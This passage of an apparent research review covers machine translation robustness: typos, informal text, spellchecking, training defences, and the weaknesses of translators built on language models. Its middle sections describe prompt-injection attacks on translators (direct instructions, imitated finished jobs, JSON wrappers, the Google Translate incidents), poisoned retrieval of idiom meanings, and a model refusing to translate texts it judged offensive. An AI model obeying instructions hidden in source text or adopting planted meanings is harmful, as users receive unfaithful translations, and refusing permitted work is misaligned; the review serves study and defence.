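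Every other system is at least 14 times as large as the OPUS models and handles many languages, while each OPUS model handles only one language pair. Either difference might explain why OPUS declined faster. To test these explanations, Peters and Martins added M2M-1.2B, an earlier multilingual model, and two smaller versions of NLLB to the English–French swap test. NLLB-1.3B declined about as slowly as the 3.3-billion-parameter version, but M2M-1.2B declined nearly as fast as OPUS. NLLB-1.3B and M2M-1.2B are both multilingual and almost the same size, so neither property explains the difference between them. Size may still help within a family, because a 600-million-parameter NLLB declined at a rate between those of these two models.

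Tokenisation accounts for part of the gap at most. These are the average numbers of tokens per English word before and after keyboard errors, next to the slopes for those errors:

| Model | Clean | With keyboard errors | COMET-slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | −73.35 |
| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | −8.17 |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | −25.07 |

Differences in how models tokenize misspelt words don't seem to fully explain how much translation quality they lose. The OPUS tokenizer breaks these words into the most pieces, and OPUS loses the most quality, but NLLB loses three times as much as GPT-3.5 even though the two produce almost the same number of pieces. The Korean results also suggest that tokenization isn't the whole explanation. Tower splits Korean into very short pieces, so a typo leaves many of them unchanged. When every word contained a swap,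 the overlap between Tower's clean and noisy tokens was 50 out of 100, compared with 28 for NLLB, yet Tower's translations into English got slightly worse than NLLB's.

Another possible cause is the amount of training text, since a larger sample of the web contains more typos. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, propose this for tasks other than translation, because the mT5 models they tested were trained on by far the most text and lost the least accuracy to real misspellings. But Falcon and BLOOM were trained on more text than two small BERT-like models and still lost more accuracy. Peters and Martins leave the cause open.

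### Social media text

The differences between models are much smaller on text that people wrote informally than on text full of swaps. On MTNT's Reddit comments, translated from English into French, OPUS scored 77.5 on COMET and GPT-3.5 scored 81.3, with NLLB and Tower in between. This 3.8-point gap is larger than the 1.1-point gap on clean FLORES-200 text. Some of it may also come from slang and unfamiliar topics.

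To separate the effect of spelling from these other differences, Peters and Martins turned to MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mainly tweets, with versions that people have corrected by hand. It has no reference translations, so they used quality estimation. They translated the original and the corrected version of each post, scored both translations against the corrected version, and subtracted one score from the other. The difference shows how much the informal spelling cost:

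| Direction | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 6.54 | 2.73 | 1.74 | 1.15 |
| German–English | 4.04 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 1.32 |
| English–Spanish | 4.51 | 2.16 | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| Spanish–English | 2.80 | 2.39 | 1.98 | 0.91 |

The models rank in the same order as for English–French swaps, which supports using artificial typos to rank them, but the gaps between them differ in size. From English into German, OPUS lost 19 times as much as GPT-3.5 on swapped letters, but less than six times as much on the tweets. Translating abbreviations and phonetic spellings probably requires knowledge that repairing a swap does not. In the study by Nishimwe and colleagues, two later language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, beat NLLB on three of the four sets of informal text without special instructions.

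### Typing errors in 2025 and 2026

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested translation on newer open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. They wrote a program, MulTypo, that imitates typing errors in 12 languages. It uses each language's own keyboard layout, picks long words more often, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. It never alters numbers or the first letter of a word. People judged 10 of 15 English sentences with MulTypo's errors to be natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 with random edits.

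For one model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, they compared MulTypo with random edits and with Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues' list of misspellings from Wikipedia. The table shows translation scores on FLORES-200, averaged over four languages (higher is better):

| Errors per 100 words | MulTypo | Random edits | Wikipedia misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.35 | 35.47 | 35.20 |
| 40 | 31.39 | 30.16 | 28.12 |
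| 70 | 29.68 | 24.21 | 22.47 |

The source of the errors hardly matters at 10 errors per 100 words, which is already several times the rate on Reddit. At 70 per 100, the Wikipedia misspellings did more than twice as much additional damage as MulTypo's errors. But the Wikipedia list also contains edits that replace one word with another. In one French pair, "veux" becomes "veut", a different form of the same verb, and in one Hindi pair a word for "and" becomes an unrelated verb. Part of the drop may therefore reflect changes in the meaning of the source text, so the result doesn't show that real mistakes are worse than simulated ones.

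Typos did less harm when the models translated from English than when they translated into it, particularly with Armenian and Georgian as the other language. Peters and Martins had found the same for letter swaps with Tower and GPT-3.5, but the opposite with OPUS for all four languages. Language models are trained mostly on English text, which may be why they handle misspelt English best. Larger models were often more robust. With 10 errors per 100 words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. These figures are averages over five tests, only one of which was translation. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

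Users can also mistype the instruction that tells a language model to translate. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) found that such errors affected translation quality less than the choice of wording for the instruction did.

Three other recent studies examine particular languages more closely, but they test classification or question answering, not translation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) covers Korean, *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) covers Japanese, and *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers French.

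| Study | Task | Share of text with errors | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee | Korean exam questions with four options | 5–25% of syllables | Up to 10.0 points |
| Mibayashi and Ohshima | Japanese questions with four options | 10% of eligible characters or words | Consistent for mistyped letters, small for wrong conversions |
| Yu and colleagues | Seven French tasks with fixed answers | About 5% of words for apostrophes, 10% for accents and typos | 0.6–1.8 points |
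| Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues | Inference, finding names and recognising requests, in six languages | 8–15% of words | 2.3–4.3 points on average |

The Korean and Japanese studies include errors that tests on alphabetic text miss. Korean writers type letters that the computer assembles into syllable blocks, so leaving out the last letter of 감 produces another valid syllable, 가, and nothing marks it as a typo. Swapping letters within a syllable reduced accuracy more in the larger of two models from the same family. In Japanese, a writer who types "sanka" can select 酸化 (oxidation) by mistake instead of 参加 (participation).

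Wrong choices of this kind had little effect on the Japanese test scores, but they could still harm translation. A model can choose the right one of four options without understanding every word of the question, and the options themselves give clues to the intended word. A translation model has to render every word, and if it translates 酸化 literally, a sentence about participation becomes one about oxidation. Yu and colleagues also found that typos worsened the probabilities that models assigned to the possible answers, which accuracy doesn't fully capture.

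### Correcting the source text first

Spellchecking can recover some of the translation quality lost to typos, but it can also make translation worse. When Belinkov and Bisk replaced each real misspelling with the first suggestion from Google's spellchecker, Google Translate regained 4.7 BLEU in French and 6.4 in German, though it remained far below its scores on clean text. In Czech, it lost another 1.1 BLEU. The spellchecker often offered a long list of forms of the same Czech word, and the first was not necessarily the right one.

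Peters and Martins corrected English text with JamSpell, a fast spellchecker that considers three words at a time, and with a 1.2-billion-parameter version of mT5 that they trained to fix misspellings. When at least half the words had artificial errors, the mT5 corrector raised OPUS's English–French score by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without it. Correcting text that had no errors did little harm, lowering scores by at most 0.11 points with mT5 and less than half a point with JamSpell.

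The results on MTNT's Reddit comments were quite different:

| Source text | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 77.51 | 79.20 | 80.65 | 81.33 |
| Corrected by JamSpell | 76.42 | 78.09 | 79.17 | 79.68 |
| Corrected by mT5 | 76.41 | 77.88 | 79.34 | 80.16 |
| Best of the three for each sentence | 78.65 | 80.11 | 81.59 | 82.16 |

Both correctors made every system worse by at least a point. Reddit comments contain few misspellings to fix and many unusual words that a corrector can wrongly change. With Tower as the translator, mT5's corrections improved 29% of the sentences and damaged 35%. The last row always uses whichever version gives the best translation, so it shows the possible gain from correcting only when it helps.

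Correction therefore makes sense for a weak translator and text with many plain typos. For a strong translator, or for informal text, the corrector is likely to introduce more errors than it removes. In an example from Lee and Lee, a Korean correction model turned a garbled question about accounting information into a fluent question about information in general. A translator given the corrected sentence would be unable to recover the missing word.

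Lee and Lee also trained a simple classifier to tell clean questions from misspelt ones using the internal states of language models. When given a clean question and a misspelt one with a type of error it had not seen in training, it rated the misspelt question as more likely to be misspelt about 90% to 94% of the time. They used the classifier to decide when a model should reason before answering. A translation service could presumably use a similar one to decide when to ask users what they meant.

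### Average harm and the worst case

Belinkov and Bisk called their misspelt sentences adversarial examples, but they did not search for the most damaging errors. Neither did Peters and Martins or the later studies of typing errors. The scores from all these studies therefore estimate average harm, not the worst case.

A sentence of 25 five-letter words has 100 possible swaps of adjacent letters, four in each word. Suppose that 99 of them leave the translation intact and one makes the model leave out "not". A person who makes one random swap has a 1% chance of causing that error, so the average loss in translation quality is negligible. An attacker who can submit all 100 versions always succeeds. Even without an attacker, a service that translated a million such messages, each with one random swap, would reverse the meaning of about 10,000.

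GPT-3.5's good average does not rule this out. If every sentence had one dangerous swap that lowered its score by 17 COMET points, and all other swaps were harmless, putting a random swap in every word would produce the dangerous one in about a quarter of sentences. The average loss would then be 17 / 4, or about 4.3 points. GPT-3.5's slope for English–French swaps was −4.46, which is a similar loss. Its losses may well be spread much more evenly, but the average can't show whether they are.

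Errors chosen by an attacker did much more harm than random ones to some older models. *Adv-BERT* showed this for single typos, and Ebrahimi and colleagues showed it for attacks that remove a chosen word from a translation. A model that repairs nearly every typo leaves an attacker fewer failures to find, so better average robustness probably makes attacks harder, but how much harder has to be measured separately.

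For single typos, that measurement can be made by trying every swap in every sentence, without gradients or a clever search. This would take about 100,000 translations for a test set the size of FLORES-200, if its sentences were like the one in the example. People would then have to read only the worst translation of each sentence and check that the swap had not produced a different word, as when "form" becomes "from".

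## What new weaknesses do translators built on large language models have?

Language models handle typing errors better than older translation systems do, but they have other weaknesses, several of which come from the instruction to translate. One is prompt injection, where the model follows a request in the source text instead of translating it. This can happen because the model receives the instruction and the source text as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark the boundary between them, but the model follows those labels only because it has learned to, and nothing enforces them.

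An older encoder-decoder translator such as Marian was trained only on source texts and their translations, so it translates "Answer this question" into German instead of treating it as an instruction. This protection comes from the training rather than the encoder-decoder design. Google's T5 is also an encoder-decoder model, but it performs several tasks and its input begins with the name of the task, so it receives instruction and text together, as a large language model does.

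Even without an attacker, a model can respond to the source text instead of translating it. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions, notes that this is common when people use language models to translate instructions. *MDER-DR* (2026), a paper on question answering, uses a translation prompt that twice tells the model not to answer the question it is translating, the second time in capitals. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) likewise uses a prompt that tells the model to treat the source text as plain text and ignore any instructions in it.

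### When larger models do worse

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, measured how often models answer a question that they should translate. They used mBART50 to translate the 817 English questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, into German, French, Romanian and Russian, and removed bad translations by hand. To attack the models, they put a one-sentence instruction before each question to answer it instead of translating it.

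They tested GPT-3, Llama 2 and T5, along with versions of each further trained to follow instructions (InstructGPT, Llama 2-chat and FLAN-T5). The models had between 61 million and 175 billion parameters. Some prompts included one example translation and others none.

BLEU proved unsuitable for scoring. For the reference "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?", a good translation that used "films" and "offensiveness" scored 23. The answer "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive" scored 39, because it repeats a longer run of the reference's words. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted the outputs that ended with a question mark, as every reference does. These are averages over the models:

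| Direction | Clean question | With injected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| German–English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| English–German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| French–English | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| English–French | 73.9% | 54.5% |

The models failed more often on English questions, even without an attack. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that questions distract a model more in its strongest language. T5 and FLAN-T5 were tested only on translation from English, which skews the average gap somewhat, but the other model families showed the same pattern.

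Larger models did worse in some conditions. From English into German and French, the accuracy of GPT-3 and InstructGPT under attack peaked at the second or third of four sizes and then fell steeply. Llama 2's accuracy fell steadily as the model grew when the prompt contained no example translation. This decline is meaningful only for translation into English. In the other direction, Llama 2 mostly copied the English question, and the copy counted as a success because it kept the question mark. Llama 2-chat did worst at its middle size, and T5 and FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend.

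A single example translation prevented Llama 2's decline, and two GPT-3.5 models did not share the weakness of the largest GPT-3 model, though they were reportedly the same size. Size alone is therefore a poor explanation. A larger model may be better at recognising the injected request, and may need an example or further training to prioritise the translation task.

### The attack at WMT

*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) extended the test to all language pairs in the general translation task of the 2024 WMT conference. It kept the direct instruction and added an attack that imitates a finished translation job and then sets a new task. Variants of this attack include an example question and its answer, or wrap everything in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

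GPT-4o-mini classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives the percentage of translations, then the percentage of answers. "Specialised" systems are language models further trained on translation, and "online" systems are four anonymised commercial services.

| Input | General-purpose language models | Specialised language models | Other entrants | Online systems |
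|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question | 92 / 6 | 93 / 6 | 62 / 6 | 91 / 7 |
| Direct instruction | 48 / 46 | 65 / 26 | 40 / 22 | 76 / 14 |
| Imitation job | 44 / 39 | 52 / 31 | 18 / 30 | 49 / 32 |
| Imitation job with example | 36 / 36 | 52 / 27 | 17 / 23 | 51 / 28 |
| Imitation job in JSON | 67 / 13 | 76 / 10 | 25 / 13 | 78 / 6 |
| Imitation job with example in JSON | 47 / 22 | 76 / 10 | 23 / 14 | 77 / 6 |

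The direct instruction roughly halved how often general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 produced translations. The specialised models were less affected, although many of them are smaller. Results for the "other" group don't show whether older designs are immune, because the group includes systems of unknown design and many of its systems translated even the clean questions badly.

The figures for the imitation attack are less trustworthy. GPT-4o-mini classified 32% of the online systems' outputs as answers, but 92% ended with a question mark. At least 24% were therefore both, and few real answers end with a question mark. The source text in this attack already looks like a conversation about translation, which may have led to misclassifications. The results for the direct attack are more consistent: 38% of the general-purpose models' outputs lacked a question mark, reasonably close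 to the 46% that GPT-4o-mini classified as answers.

In the Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese tests, Miceli-Barone and Sun tried each attack in both English and the source language. The English attacks were no longer clearly stronger. With the direct instruction, the general-purpose models gave answers 23 percentage points less often when the attack was in English. Good translators were somewhat harder to attack, but BLEU on clean questions explained only 14% of the variation in attack success between systems.

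The test suites published at WMT in 2025 did not include a successor. In its next call for test suites, WMT (2026) let contributors specify a prompt for each source text, so they can test different instructions with the same text. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the 2026 general task also added instructions on how to translate. A translator that accepts requests about tone or terminology is more useful, but it has to follow those requests while ignoring similar ones in the source text.

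### Google Translate answers questions

In February 2026, users discovered that Google Translate would sometimes answer a question in the source text instead of translating it. They triggered this by combining a question in one language with an instruction in the target language. According to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026), this happened only in the new Advanced mode, and switching to Classic mode avoided it. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* links the behaviour to Google's switch to its Gemini language models in December 2025 and reports that one user obtained dangerous content the same way.

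The reports show that the attack worked on a widely used service, but they don't establish how often. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* found that it mostly affected certain languages, such as Chinese and Japanese. Some users could not reproduce it. One likely reason, given by the blogger paigehai in *google translate pwned prompt injection attack reveals base model behaviours*, is that Google first released Advanced mode only in the United States and India. A failed attempt elsewhere may have reached the older system, so it would not show that Google had fixed the problem.

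Google had not commented publicly by 9 February, and it is unclear whether the company has changed the service since. The exact model is also unknown. The service named a Gemini version when users asked, but language models often misidentify themselves.

In these cases, users knowingly attacked their own translations. The risk is greater for people who translate someone else's text. For example, someone drafting a contract could include an instruction that changes its English translation. None of the reports describes such an attack on Google Translate.

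### Mistakes in the instruction

Users can also weaken a translator accidentally by writing the prompt badly. Schmidtová and colleagues took four prompts from systems at WMT 2024 and introduced seven kinds of error, including phonetic spellings ("Tranzlate thees"), clumsy phrasing and random letters, but left the language names and source text intact. Six language models then translated 500 passages in each of three language pairs.

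The correlation between translation quality and the damaged prompt's similarity to the original was 0.77 for random letters, 0.75 for phonetic spellings, 0.49 for ordinary misspellings and 0.18 for clumsy phrasing. These correlations measure how consistently quality falls as the prompt gets worse, not how far it falls. One of the four prompts worked better with clumsy phrasing, perhaps because the original was poor.

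Most of the damage was to the form of the output. The models more often repeated the source text, explained their word choices or wrote in the wrong language, while the translations themselves changed little. A person can pick the translation out of the extra text, but a program that publishes the whole output will publish the extra text too. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

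Models often translated correctly even when random letters had made the instruction unreadable to a person. The intact language names and source text were apparently enough to identify the task. A mistake in the name of the target language might do more harm, but the experiment did not test this.

### Wrong material from retrieval

Some translation systems look up difficult expressions in a dictionary or on the web and add what they find to the prompt. This technique, called retrieval augmentation, creates another way for text in the prompt to mislead the model. *Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studied it with idioms in ten language pairs, using 200 examples from each. The models were given the correct meaning of the idiom, no meaning, or one of four faulty versions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

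GPT-4o-mini rated how faithfully each translation conveyed the idiom, from 0 to 3. The table shows average fidelity for two Qwen models, with COMET scores for the first. The examples are for the Finnish idiom "kankkulan kaivoon":

| Meaning supplied | Example | Qwen2.5-7B, fidelity | Qwen2.5-7B, COMET | Qwen3-8B, fidelity | Qwen3-8B with reasoning, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.2 | 65.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
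| Correct | down the drain | 2.3 | 72.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct, words reordered | drain the down | 2.1 | 71.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Literal | to Kankkula's well | 1.4 | 66.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Literal, altered | to Kankkula's house | 1.2 | 64.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposite | to good use | 0.8 | 66.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Giving the models an idiom's correct meaning helped a lot, and they coped well when the words of that meaning were out of order. When given the opposite meaning, they performed worse than with no help. Claude Sonnet 4 showed similar trends on three of the idiom datasets.

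To test whether the models used the supplied meaning, Sun and colleagues counted how often it appeared in the translation when it had been absent from the model's unaided attempt. For French idioms, Qwen2.5-7B adopted the supplied meaning in 68% of cases when it was the opposite of the true one and in 67% when it was correct. The second figure leaves out correct meanings that the model already knew, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the model clearly did little to filter out false information. It also became more confident in its translation of the idiom when given the opposite meaning, so low confidence would not have revealed the error.

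Reasoning made matters worse for Qwen3-8B. Its reasoning often included a statement that the supplied meaning conflicted with the sentence, but its translation used that meaning anyway. This result comes from one small model and may not apply to larger reasoning models. Opposite meanings are also an extreme test, since a dictionary search is more likely to return a literal translation, which did little harm. However, a malicious editor of an online dictionary could supply an opposite meaning.

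### Fluent text that is no translation

The usual metrics rely on the output being an attempt to translate the source text. If a model answers a question instead of translating it, the answer can still be fluent, on topic and full of the reference's words, so it can beat a good translation on BLEU. COMET was trained on ratings of ordinary translations, so its training data may include little output of other kinds. Schmidtová and colleagues warn that COMET can give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian.

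COMET can also miss an error in a small part of a sentence. When Qwen2.5-7B was given the opposite of an idiom's meaning, its fidelity score was a third lower than when it was given no meaning, but its COMET score was about a point higher. Sun and colleagues had three linguists rate 50 unaided translations per model in each of three language pairs. The linguists' ratings had a correlation of 0.32 to 0.57 with COMET scores and 0.78 to 0.92 with fidelity scores.

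Low scores can also mislead. The specialised models at WMT scored 29.0 BLEU on the plain imitation job and only 17.2 on its JSON version, although GPT-4o-mini classified many more of the outputs as translations in the JSON version. An evaluator who relied on BLEU would have concluded that the JSON attack was more successful. Nishimwe and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, besides refusing texts that it treated as offensive, sometimes produced no translation of very short texts, such as a lone hashtag, which also lowers an average score.

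Developers increasingly use language models to judge translations, as *North Small Translate* (2026) does for a translation model from Cohere. But a judge that reads the source text also reads any instruction an attacker has put there. Narrow questions may make the judge's task easier. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (2025) describes a benchmark whose judge checks, for example, whether a translated coding request is still a coding request and whether it is in the right language.

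*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes separate scores for instruction following and translation quality. The instruction-following judge receives the instruction and the output, but not the source text. It can detect the wrong language or added commentary. But if the model answers an English question in German instead of translating it, the output could pass this check, and the quality judge, which compares the output with the source text, would have to catch the error.

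## What makes translation models more robust, and at what cost?

Developers can make a translation model more robust by changing how they train it, how it reads text, or what input it receives during use. Researchers designed most of these defences for misspelt or reworded source texts, so they do little to stop a model from following instructions in the text.

### Training on misspelt text

The simplest defence is to put errors into the source side of the training data and leave the translations unchanged. The model then learns to translate "whle" the same way as "whale". Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether artificial errors prepare a model for the errors people really make.

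Belinkov and Bisk trained their charCNN model on text with different types of error. These are its German–English BLEU scores:

| Training text | Clean | Keyboard errors | Shuffled letters | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard errors | 32.9 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 13.9 |
| Shuffled letters | 33.7 | 3.0 | 33.6 | 14.5 |
| Real misspellings | 25.8 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 34.6 |
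| Mixture of all three | 31.3 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Training on one type of error nearly eliminated the damage from that type but barely reduced the damage from others. Training on either type of artificial error didn't help with real misspellings, and training on real misspellings lowered the score on clean text by 9 BLEU. The score of 34.6 on misspelled text is probably inflated, because the training and test misspellings came from the same list.

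Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got better results with lighter and more varied noise. They left 60% of words intact and divided the rest equally among deleted, inserted, replaced and swapped letters. They also drew new errors each time a sentence was used in training, so the model was trained on many versions of each word, including the correct one. On a test with real misspellings in 39% of words, training with this noise raised German–English BLEU from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering about half of the BLEU lost to the misspellings. Scores on clean text changed by less than 1 BLEU in all three languages tested.

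The type of error used in training seems to explain much of the disagreement. When Karpukhin and colleagues removed deletions from their mixture of training noise, the score on real misspellings fell from 23.3 to 15.0, while removing swaps hardly changed it. Belinkov and Bisk had not trained on artificial deletions, although about a third of the real German errors they examined were missing letters. The amount of noise probably caused the harm to clean text. Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word for which they had a misspelling, so their model rarely saw those words spelt correctly. The two teams also used different kinds of network, which may account for some of the difference.

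The gain is much smaller at realistic error rates. With real misspellings in 2.4% of words, close to the rate that Michel and Neubig found on Reddit, noise training added only 0.2 BLEU in German, less than the 0.7 it lost on clean text. On actual Reddit comments, it raised BLEU by 0.5 from French into English and lowered it by 0.5 from English into French. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty there is new words, slang and short forms such as "catho" for "catholique", which random letter errors don't resemble.

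Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate Reddit more closely. They inserted spelling errors, swear words, emoticons and stray function words into European Parliament text, but training on the result lowered the French–English score on Reddit comments from 14.4 to 13.5 BLEU. Training on round-trip translations raised the score to 20.5. To make these, they translated 100,000 French parliamentary sentences into English and back with models trained on TED talks and Reddit comments, using a tag to select the Reddit style. Training on 10,000 real Reddit comments with human translations raised the score to 22.5, which suggests that the artificial text is better used to supplement real examples than to replace them.

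### Making internal states agree

Noise training checks only whether the model produces the right translation. Stability training, which Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, also pushes the encoder to produce similar vectors for a sentence x and its perturbed version x′. It adds three losses together:

L_true + L_inv + L_noisy

L_true is the ordinary translation loss on x, and L_noisy is the loss for producing the same translation from x′. L_inv comes from a second network, the discriminator, which uses the encoder's vectors to classify the source text as clean or perturbed. Training improves the discriminator's predictions while adjusting the encoder to make the two kinds of text harder to distinguish. If the discriminator can't distinguish them, it gives each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. In the experiment the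 loss settled at about 0.68.

The perturbations either replaced a fifth of the words with others that had similar vectors, or added a little random noise to every word's vector. On clean Chinese–English news, BLEU rose from 41.4 to 43.6 with word replacement and to 44.4 with vector noise. Most of the gain from word replacement came from ordinary training on perturbed sentences (L_noisy). Without the discriminator, the model still reached 42.9.

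Stability training is also harder to run. Each step has to process a perturbed copy of every sentence, and the BLEU score initially fell by up to 7 points, then oscillated as it recovered.

### Attacking the model while it trains

Random perturbations may miss a model's weakest points. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) use the model's own gradient to choose the perturbations. The method is "doubly" adversarial because it changes both the source text and the words that the decoder reads as its own earlier output. For a source text x with reference translation y, it works as follows:

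1. It picks a quarter of the source positions at random, and a language model proposes ten words that fit each position.
2. At each position it takes the candidate whose vector lies most nearly in the direction that increases the loss. If e is the old word's vector, e′ the candidate's and g the gradient, this is the candidate with the largest cosine between e′ − e and g. The result is x′.
3. During training, a decoder normally predicts each word from the correct preceding words, z. The method replaces half of these in the same way, favouring words that attention links to the changed source words. The result is z′.
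4. The model trains to produce y from x′ and z′.

The full loss is

L = L_clean + L_robust + L_lm(source) + L_lm(target)

where L_robust is the average of −log P(y | x′, z′) over the training data. The last two terms train the language models that propose the candidates.

Step 3 prepares the decoder for its own mistakes and contributed most of the improvement. With all the other losses in place, the validation score was 45.1 with no replacements, 45.2 with replacements only in the source text, 46.3 with replacements only in the decoder's input, and 47.0 with both.

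On clean text, the method improved Chinese-to-English translation by an average of 2.25 BLEU across several test sets, with a largest gain of 2.8. It improved English-to-German translation by 1.6 BLEU with the larger of two models and by 1.0 with the smaller. Generating the replacements adds at most 20% to the training time.

However, *Addressing the Vulnerability of NMT in Input Perturbations* (Xu, Aw and colleagues, 2021) gives reason to doubt that the Chinese–English gain required adversarial training. On the five news test sets used in that paper, Cheng and colleagues' published scores average 42.7 for the ordinary Transformer and 45.0 for doubly adversarial training. Xu and colleagues' ordinary Transformer also averaged 45.0. It differed in settings mainly by using heavier dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. Much of the published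 gain could therefore come from a general benefit that better tuning also provides, although the two teams prepared their data somewhat differently and adversarial training might still improve a well-tuned model.

This objection applies less to the results on noisy text. When Cheng and colleagues replaced 15% of the words with similar ones, the ordinary model kept 80% of its score on clean text and the adversarially trained model kept 85%.

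Stability training and doubly adversarial training may have a drawback that these tests would miss. Both methods keep the original translation as the correct answer even when a replacement changes the meaning of the source text. If the language model proposes replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday", the translation model learns to write "Monday" when the source text contains "Tuesday". The tests on noisy text also use the original reference translations, so they reward a model for ignoring such a change.

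### Changing how the model reads

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that randomly replacing characters disturbs the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words at the same rate. A model that processes text differently can avoid some of this disturbance.

BPE-dropout, the most robust method on artificial typos in Niu and colleagues' comparison, keeps subword tokens but varies the splits during training. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) skips each merge with a probability of 10%, so "unrelated" might be split into un / rel / ated one time and un / relat / ed another. The model therefore trains more on small pieces that would otherwise appear mainly in rare words, so they are more familiar when a typo breaks a common word into them.

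BPE-dropout, which randomly varies how words are split into subwords during training, improved translation by 1.6 to 2.3 BLEU when 10% of words were misspelled, even though the models had not trained on artificial misspellings. It also improved translation of clean text by 0.5 to 1.5 BLEU. It makes training sentences about 25% longer in tokens, and some models need more training steps. After training, the model uses the normal splits and is only about 3% slower. With 16 million training pairs, using BPE-dropout on both languages lowered the clean-text score from 34.4 to 33.7 BLEU, while using it only on the source text raised the score to 34.8.

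Byte-level models don't use subword tokens. The model in *ByT5* (2021) reads the bytes that a computer stores text as, usually one per letter in English. If a writer leaves the "p" out of "development", ten of the eleven bytes remain in the same order, whereas the subword tokens all change. But a smaller change in the input doesn't guarantee a good translation, as char2char's poor results on swapped letters showed.

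Reading text as bytes need not reduce translation quality on clean text. *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?* (Edman, Sarti and colleagues, 2023) compared ByT5 with mT5, a similar model that reads subword tokens. With 400 training pairs, ByT5 led by up to 10 points on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. With 4.5 million pairs, it led by 1.2 points, and COMET showed no significant difference. The main drawback is speed. ByT5 was 1.5 to 2.6 times slower than mT5 at transliteration and 6.4 to 9.5 times slower on a classification test. Edman and colleagues recommend it where speed is not critical.

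The model in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* takes an image of the source text as input. A program renders the sentence in grayscale and cuts it into overlapping vertical slices, and a small image network turns each slice into a vector. The rest of the model is an ordinary Transformer that outputs subword tokens. "Really" and "rea11y" look alike, so they produce similar slices, even though a subword tokenizer splits the second into five pieces. When Latin letters replaced identical-looking Cyrillic ones in Russian text, the visual model's score barely dropped, while the subword model's fell towards zero. On German with scrambled letters, the visual model scored 25.9 BLEU and the subword model 1.9.

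The visual model's advantage was smaller and less consistent on natural errors. On French Reddit comments, it scored 26.3 BLEU and the subword model 26.4. On Japanese comments, it scored 5.2 and the subword model 4.3, but both translated badly. On clean TED talks, the visual model scored 0.4 to 1.3 BLEU lower than the subword model in six languages and 1.5 higher in German.

Reading smaller units makes the input longer. The table gives the average length of a German sentence in the TED data and the training time relative to subword tokens:

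| Input | Units per sentence | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 32.3 | 1.0× |
| Single characters | 104.3 | 2.3× |
| Image slices, every 5 pixels | 130.5 | 3.9× |
| Image slices, every 10 pixels | 65.5 | 2.0× |
| Image slices, every 20 pixels | 33.0 | 1.2× |

A Transformer's encoder compares every unit with every other, so 3.2 times as many units require about 10 times as many comparisons. Training time grows by a smaller factor because much of the other computation increases only in proportion to length or not at all. Spacing the slices further apart saves time but usually lowers translation quality.

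### Noisy examples and cleaner input

A user can try to make a language model more robust without training it, by putting a few misspelt source texts and their correct translations in the prompt. These examples can show the model that it should repair typos, and whether it should keep slang. But they make every request longer and could mislead the model. For instance, if all the examples correct unusual spellings, the model may "correct" a product name.

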